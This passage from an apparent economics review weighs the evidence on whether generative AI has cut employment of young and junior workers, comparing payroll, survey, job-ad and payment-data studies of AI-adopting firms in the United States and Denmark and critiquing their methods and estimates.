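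Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records and found the opposite, with the link to AI exposure growing stronger and the link to remote work shrinking. Since the methods were nearly the same, the disagreement probably comes from the data, including how each source identifies a junior employee. ADP has actual payrolls and ages, but its sample of firms is less representative, so neither study settles the question.

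Controlling for education weakens the ADP result more than any other control does, and roughly halves it in the longer sample. The drop is hard to interpret because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. If something unrelated to AI hurt the job market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The paper treats the two estimates as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 percentage points.

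Overhiring in technology appears to explain little of the result, which hardly changes without computer occupations and is only slightly smaller without technology firms. These checks also count against the explanation that a 2022 change in American tax law reduced hiring by making software development more expensive. They don't rule out overhiring in the offices of banks, retailers or manufacturers.

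The whole job market has been hard on young people. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that when firms neither hire nor fire much, people without a job suffer first. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have lagged among young adults at every level of education.

General weakness in the job market can't directly explain why employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs while it grew among their peers in other jobs. It could explain this indirectly, because people usually enter exposed jobs at 22 or later, after a degree, so a hiring slump would shrink that age group faster there than in occupations where people start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree. They also found one among workers aged 18 to 21, though that group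 is small and its numbers are erratic. General weakness probably widens the gap, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

### Whether the gap exists outside ADP

The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records. In the survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in the ADP records was 13.2 points over about the same period.

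The two sources give similar results for office-based industries, however. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs, and by smaller amounts in other industries. The Census Bureau's 2024 change to the survey's population weights accounts for some of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the American economy as a whole, but a gap of roughly that size in office-based industries doesn't depend on which firms use ADP.

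### Hires and departures in government records

Tucker's working paper uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from administrative records that link workers to their employers. The indicators break down employment by industry and state but not by occupation, so an accountant at a factory counts as a manufacturing worker. In the fifth of industries within states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries.

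Tucker attributes most of the fall to fewer hires. Compared with older workers in the same industries, young people got fewer newly created jobs, which looks like avoided hires, and fewer jobs replacing someone who had left, which looks like attrition. Both changed abruptly around the time of ChatGPT's release, but employment, hiring and departures also show some signs of an earlier shift around the start of the pandemic.

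Meng and Chen used the same records to examine whether the decline comes from hiring. They compared ages 22 to 24 with ages 35 to 44, and industries exposed to AI with other industries, in 21 states whose records cover two earlier recessions. The table gives the change in employment in log points. Each column starts from the average of a year shortly before the downturn or the release of ChatGPT, and the last column ends in late 2025.

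| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 (could be zero) |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative loss of young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

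The last row takes the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers and subtracts the same gap for older ones. In the recent period, young workers in exposed industries fell 22.5 points behind those in other industries, and older workers fell 4.7 points behind. The difference is 17.8 points, or about 16 percent.

Young workers in these industries suffered almost the same relative loss in two recessions long before generative AI, so an ordinary hiring slump can produce this pattern. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both recessions, but apparently not this time. The recent loss among young workers is also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession, which was −8.4 to +8.3 points in data from 2004 to 2019.

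Missing hires and extra departures can each appear to be the main cause of the loss, depending on whether the count includes jobs that begin and end in the same quarter. When Meng and Chen included these jobs, departures made up about 80 percent of the relative loss from hires and departures together. When they left them out, missing hires made up 62 percent. Someone hired in January who leaves in February adds one hire and one departure to the first count and nothing to the second, but employment in April is the same in both cases.

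The second method seems better suited to measuring avoided hires, since a firm that decides it needs fewer people will mainly reduce the number of hires who stay. Its results also agree with Tucker's. In Meng and Chen's reconstruction of Tucker's measures, lasting hires of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 18 percent relative to other industries by early 2025, while departures from continuing jobs fell by about 15 percent.

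Another of their results supports the hiring-slump explanation. In exposed industries, hiring rates fell by a slightly smaller proportion for young workers than for older workers. Young people change jobs often, so their numbers depend on constant hiring. If a firm normally hires 20 people a quarter for every 100 young employees and 5 for every 100 older ones, halving both rates means 10 fewer young hires and 2.5 fewer older ones. Young employment could therefore fall faster even if employers had not turned against juniors in particular. The hiring rate is an imperfect test, though, because it is measured against current staff. Tucker finds that the rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025 simply because fewer of them were left on the payroll.

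Meng and Chen also examined the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, which records occupations. They found almost no relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs until June 2025, then a decline of about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. In that period, the number of young people in exposed jobs was about the same as in 2022, while the number in other jobs had grown by about 8 percent. The relative decline nearly disappears if every combination of occupation and state is given equal weight, so it is weak support for the payroll studies.

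### Why totals have barely moved

The Yale Budget Lab tracks whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing unusually fast. Its first report found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as one of the researchers explains in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. A later update found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The occupational mix had changed a little faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but followed a similar course.

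These findings are compatible with the ADP study, which also finds no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms in the study grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A shortfall of 21 percentage points among the young workers in those two groups amounts to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in national totals.

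Graduate unemployment should be more sensitive, because many of the people not hired would be recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in it in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Some graduates may have taken less exposed jobs, since those jobs grew and the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 at ADP's firms fell by only about 2 percent. If so, the effect of not hiring them would show up less as unemployment than as graduates working in jobs they didn't train for.

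Jobs at new firms may also obscure part of the change in employment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes jobs lost or gained at existing firms from jobs that come with new firms and products. As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing ones lost almost a million. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms had fallen behind by 1982. The extra jobs at newer firms seem to have come later, though that estimate is imprecise.

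Esposito and Zhang looked for the same sequence in workplace job gains and losses up to the first quarter of 2026. They found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and either its job gains or its job losses. In their model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years would cause a dip of only a quarter of a percent. They therefore consider the result consistent with either a slow effect or no effect. Industry totals are also an imprecise measure here, because they combine exposed and unexposed jobs and workers of all ages.

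### How much a null result can hide

When a study finds no statistically significant effect, the true effect may be zero or too small for the data to detect. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) estimated how large the true effect could be.

In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported spending 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours as a result. Each hour with AI therefore saved about 0.36 hours. The benchmark is how much employment would fall if employers used all of the saved time to reduce it. For an occupation whose workers spend 10 percent of their time using AI, that would be about 3.6 percent.

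Meng and Chen used data from the Current Population Survey to redo the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. The largest negative response within the margin of error is 0.39, or a fall in employment of about 3.9 percent in the same occupation. Since this is larger than the benchmark of 0.36, the comparison can't rule out that every hour saved has already reduced employment. A second comparison, based on work by Chandar, was even less precise, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

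Time savings of 1.4 to 2.2 percent across roughly 160 million American workers equal about 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. An effect of that size could still be hidden in data that seem to show nothing, and it could consist entirely of avoided hires. By the same calculation, job losses much larger than the time saved are unlikely. AI can't have removed a tenth of office jobs, for example, without the loss appearing in these comparisons, unless people use AI far more than they report.

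The calculation makes the strong assumptions that AI use is proportional to the exposure score and that every occupation responds alike. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save. Meng and Chen chose their method after the main results were known, so the closeness of 0.39 to 0.36 shouldn't be taken too literally. A third comparison, which used official occupation statistics, suggests that the data are far from settling the question. Its margin of error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent before it could exclude the benchmark. Achieving that with a larger sample alone would take roughly four to eight times as many observations.

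### What the records reveal about employers' motives

Two findings most resemble avoided hires. Hiring of young people fell at ADP's firms without a matching rise in departures, and Tucker found a drop in both newly created and replacement jobs. Net employment figures, such as those from the two household surveys, are less informative because either fewer hires or more departures can produce the same total.

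Even a clear fall in hiring could be due to software that already works, expensive credit or managers' expectations of what AI will do next year. Meng and Chen add that their records can't distinguish a hiring freeze from employers dismissing the newest staff first or letting temporary contracts lapse.

The ADP study's best clue to motive is how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Where handing over tasks was more common by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Working with the model had no such link with young people's employment, and workers over 40 did slightly better where it was common.

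Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that difference, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But the classification describes what Claude's users do, and many of them may not work for the firms in the sample. When Meng and Chen made a similar comparison with the Current Population Survey, the result was too imprecise to distinguish between the two kinds of use.

Comparing states provides weaker evidence. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in states where people use it little. States that use a lot of AI probably also have more technology firms and more remote work, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

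Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which firms had adopted AI because ADP removes the firms' names. To identify why a firm changed its hiring, researchers would need to know whether it was already using AI, which vacancies it then opened, and whether it replaced the people who left.

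## Companies observed adopting AI: staffing and hiring afterwards

Several studies use job advertisements, employee surveys or company payments to identify firms that adopted AI. Their findings for junior staff range from a 9 percent fall to a 12 percent rise.

### Junior staff at firms that advertised for AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 281,111 US firms, using LinkedIn profiles and job ads from Revelio Labs. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's own work. A keyword search narrowed 199 million ads to about 603,000, and a language model classified 131,845 of those as ads for integrators.

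This method identified 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs. They averaged 546 employees, five times the average at other firms, and about half were in information or professional services. The ads seem to indicate real use. From early 2021 to late 2024, the share of employees' job descriptions that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters, compared with 0.7 points at other firms.

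Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then began to drop at adopters, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also find the 9 percent gap when they compare juniors with seniors at the same firm and allow for trends in each industry, so a company-wide hiring freeze can't explain it. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

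In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can speed up became rarer in adopters' ads for junior jobs but not in their ads for senior jobs. This suggests that AI displaced some junior tasks, although the evidence is only borderline significant.

### Fewer hires and fewer departures

Relative to other firms, firms that adopted AI hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter after 2022, and 1.1 fewer juniors left per quarter. The decline in junior staff therefore came from reduced hiring, as it did with warehouse automation.

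Hosseini and Lichtinger describe an 80 percent reduction in junior hiring, but they get that figure by dividing the adopters' drop of four junior hires a quarter by the average for all firms, about five. Adopters were much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a reduction of about 27 percent. The smaller figure also fits the employment result better. An average adopter had about 226 juniors and a net loss of 2.9 a quarter, which comes to 8 percent after six quarters. If it had cut its junior hiring by 80 percent, its number of juniors would have fallen by almost 30 percent.

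Even 27 percent could be too high, because the estimate compares changes in the number of hires rather than percentage changes. If every firm cut junior hiring by a fifth, hiring would fall by three people a quarter at adopters and by less than one at other firms. The estimate would include that difference in AI's effect. The 9 percent employment estimate avoids this problem because it compares proportional changes.

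The timing of the fall in junior employment is harder to explain. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator ad before 2023, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had posted one when the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon, because leaving a post empty costs less than dismissing someone later.

When firms are instead lined up by the date of their first integrator ad, junior employment is steady before the ad and 8 percent lower two years after it. This supports a link with adoption but fits poorly with the early decline. About a third of adopters posted their first ad after mid-2024, so if junior employment fell only after the ad, the average decline across all adopters by mid-2024 should have been well below 8 percent. If firms had cut hiring in anticipation, some of the decline should have appeared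 before the ads.

Overhiring is a less convincing explanation, because junior employment had not risen faster at adopters than at other firms before 2023. Adopters also hadn't reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest rate rises between 2015 and 2021. But those tests can't rule out that remote work or expensive credit had a new effect after the pandemic. Some of the integrator ads also came from firms that install AI for clients, and those firms' staffing may have changed for other reasons.

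The main estimates exclude the roughly 800 firms that hired the most, which probably include Amazon and Walmart. Adding these firms back doesn't change the main result, but each counts as only one of 281,111 firms.

### No adoption effect in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers about AI at work in 11 occupations highly exposed to it, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of jobs, pay and hours. Their late-2024 survey covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

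Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cause the decline. Total employment, hiring and departures changed no differently at these workplaces than at others, both overall and among early-career staff. This held even where the employer also supplied a chatbot and training. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings and hours of more than 2 percent.

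This is strong evidence that something other than a firm's own adoption can reduce young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI saves no labour, because the comparison workplaces also used AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use and provided a chatbot and training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily.

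Daily use therefore differed by 21 percentage points. If each daily user saved a tenth of their working time and employers reduced staffing to match, staffing in the two groups would differ by about 2 percent, which is close to the smallest effect the study could detect.

Most Danish employers don't seem to have turned the time saved into job cuts. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent that time on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots also took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. These new tasks are a form of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, occurring within existing jobs.

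### Where the 10 percent growth figure comes from

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI. The finding comes from *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who work for Revelio Labs and for Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments.

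The researchers linked payments by 21,559 US firms to Revelio's staffing records. They counted a firm as an adopter when it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, because firms that never adopted had already been growing more slowly. The table shows average changes over the first 24 months after adoption.

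| | Lower two-thirds by AI spending per employee | Top third |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Total staff | −0.6% (could be zero) | +10.2% |
| Entry-level staff | −1.7% (could be zero) | +12.0% |
| Entry-level share of staff | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

The 10 percent therefore applies only to the heaviest spenders, which employed about 5 percent of all the adopters' staff. The other group is a better guide to large firms, although 193 employees is still small for a large firm. Its total staff did not detectably change, with a margin of error from roughly −4 to +3 percent, and its workforce became slightly more senior.

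AI probably didn't cause most of the growth at the heaviest spenders. A firm with 27 employees that spends $33.67 per employee per month on AI spends about $11,000 a year. Ten percent more staff would be almost three extra people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. A company that has just raised money might well buy AI tools and hire people at the same time. About 34 percent of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 10 percent of firms that never adopted.

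Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if firms adopt AI just as they begin to expand. Among the heaviest spenders, staffing already differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the eleven pre-adoption months tested. The estimated gain also reaches 57 percent by month 24, which is hard to attribute to such small purchases. The gain is statistically clear in only one sector, information, which includes software and internet companies.

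The Copilot studies are a warning here, because an apparent increase in hiring became a decrease once researchers used contract dates.

Employee counts also exclude work that firms buy from freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's payment data to examine whether firms were replacing such work with AI. Firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces adopted AI more intensively after ChatGPT's release and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar that freelance spending fell, AI spending rose by about three cents, according to Kharazian and colleagues. Either AI was a very cheap substitute or much of the freelance spending fell for other reasons.

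### Changes in the tasks people do

A firm can also use AI to change its employees' work without changing how many people it employs. Hampole and colleagues studied this over the period from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Hampole and colleagues used a language model to find firms' AI applications in employees' résumés, then matched those applications to the tasks in each occupation. Firms' demand for an occupation fell as AI became able to do more of its tasks.

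Hampole and colleagues also found that exposure concentrated in a few of a job's tasks offset some of the fall in demand. For example, two jobs might each have ten equally long tasks and an average exposure of 30 percent. In one, AI can do three tasks completely, and the employee can spend the time saved on the other seven. In the other, AI can do 30 percent of every task, so the employee has no unaffected task to move to.

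Total employment changed little, because AI made adopting firms more productive and they needed more people in other jobs. The researchers used firms' past recruiting links with universities to separate AI's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. The main weakness of this approach is that a university that supplies AI specialists may also help a firm grow in other ways. The data also end before most firms had used generative AI for long.

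Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for similar changes in job ads. They sampled 9.4 million US ads from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to judge each ad's exposure, meaning how many of the tasks in it generative AI could speed up substantially. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

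Exposure can fall because an insurer advertises fewer jobs for claims clerks, or because it asks new clerks to write fewer letters and visit more customers. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, changes in the tasks within similar jobs for 39 percent, and the combination of the two for the rest. The mix mattered most in senior ads, where it explained 71 percent of the decline. In junior ads, both the mix and the tasks changed.

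This decline in exposure can't be read as a count of avoided hires, because it includes jobs that employers redesigned rather than eliminated. Wang and colleagues also didn't observe which firms had adopted AI, and higher interest rates could have changed the mix of jobs on offer. But their results suggest that measuring headcount alone misses a large part of how employers are adjusting.

### What managers report and expect

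Nearly 90 percent of executives surveyed in a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study said AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, according to *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026). The study covered thousands of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, according to Kharazian and colleagues. If only those firms could report an effect, about one in seven of them did.

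American surveys have found similar results. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, and gains were as common as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80 percent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

These answers don't rule out avoided hires, because a manager with a steady headcount could reasonably report no effect. In the New York Fed's survey, which had a separate question about hiring, reduced hiring was more common than layoffs.

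More managers expect job cuts than report them. Rogelberg cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which about 40 percent of employers expected to reduce staff because of AI, though some of them may never do so.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether expecting automation changes hiring plans. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they asked German tax advisers what share of the work in four occupations computers could do. They then showed a randomly chosen group of the advisers a government research institute's estimates, which were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors.

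Most employers had guessed too low, and those who saw the estimates raised their expectations of revenue and profit. They did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, or the number of vacancies they later advertised. A fee schedule largely fixes prices in German tax advice, so Brüll and colleagues infer that employers expected their clerks to serve more clients, which would mean less labour per client.

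The experiment is evidence against the idea that firms cut junior hiring as soon as they expect automation. But German tax firms have struggled for years to find clerks, so many may have had vacancies they still wanted to fill. Reading an estimate is also less persuasive than watching software do the work. Among firms that already used AI regularly, those shown the estimates planned fewer dismissals and fewer hires, which is closer to the warehouse pattern.

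### Why the results conflict

The three studies of generative AI adopters define adoption very differently.

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark | United States |
| Sign of adoption | Advertises for an AI integrator | Encourages chatbot use | Pays at least $100 a month for AI |
| Comparison group | Firms with no such ad | Workplaces that don't encourage use | Firms that adopt later |
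| Data end | March 2025 | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Junior staff | −9% | No detectable difference | No detectable change at most adopters; +12% at heaviest spenders |

The definition of adoption probably matters most. A firm that recruits someone to build AI into its work is likely to be reorganising jobs, while one that spends $100 a month on AI may have only a few chatbot subscriptions. In the job-ad study, 3.7 percent of firms count as adopters, compared with 26 percent in the payments study. Many firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group must therefore use AI, which would tend to make their estimate too small. But firms that advertise for AI integrators may differ from the rest in ways that make the estimate too large.

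Firm size explains some of the disagreement between the two American studies. The growth in the payments data comes from firms with an average of 27 employees, many of them probably start-ups. Such firms can use AI to expand and may have no layer of routine junior work to remove. The adopters in the job-ad study are 20 times larger on average, so that study is more relevant to big offices.

National differences are a less obvious explanation for the Danish result. Humlum and Vestergaard note that Danish workers use generative AI about as much as Americans do, and that hiring and firing costs are low in both countries. Low use could matter more elsewhere. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that 12 percent of workers in 35 European countries used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, with national shares ranging from under 3 to about 25 percent. He found no clear effect on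 the tasks people did, but an effect on staffing would be hard to detect where so few workers used the technology.

The studies also cover short periods. The Danish data end two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American adopters in the payments study had been using AI for an average of 13 to 15 months. Reduced hiring lowers headcount slowly, particularly when few people leave. Most of the data also predate the AI agents that can now complete long tasks alone, so a small effect in 2024 is weak evidence that the effect will be small in 2027.

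The choice of comparison group can also hide an effect. If firms reduce junior hiring because they expect to adopt AI, a comparison with firms that have already adopted it will show little difference. The Danish result could therefore be correct about adoption but not reflect an effect of expectations, although the German experiment gives little support to that explanation.

### How AI adopters differ from robot buyers

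Firms that advertised for AI integrators shifted their mix of staff towards senior people, much as French firms that bought robots shifted theirs away from production workers. But the French firms grew enough to offset the change in mix, so their number of production workers did not clearly fall. At the AI adopters, the number of juniors fell relative to other firms.

It is less clear whether the AI adopters grew overall. Juniors were about 41 percent of their staff, so a 9 percent fall in junior employment would reduce total employment by almost 4 percent. Senior employment would have to grow about 6 percent more than at other firms to offset that. Senior employment was growing faster at the adopters, but it had been since 2015, so AI can't explain the whole increase. The small, heavy-spending firms in the payments study did grow, but they added juniors faster than other staff.

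None of these studies of generative AI measures the effect on competitors, so even if adopters added jobs, those gains could come at the expense of their rivals, as happened among French manufacturers.

Staff turnover differs more sharply between firms that automated and firms that adopted AI. At Dutch firms that automated, long-serving workers became more likely to leave, and firms that imported robots got their extra hours of work from new recruits. The American AI adopters hired fewer junior staff and also lost fewer of those they had. This pattern is closer to Amazon's plan for its warehouses than to what happened at the manufacturers that bought robots.
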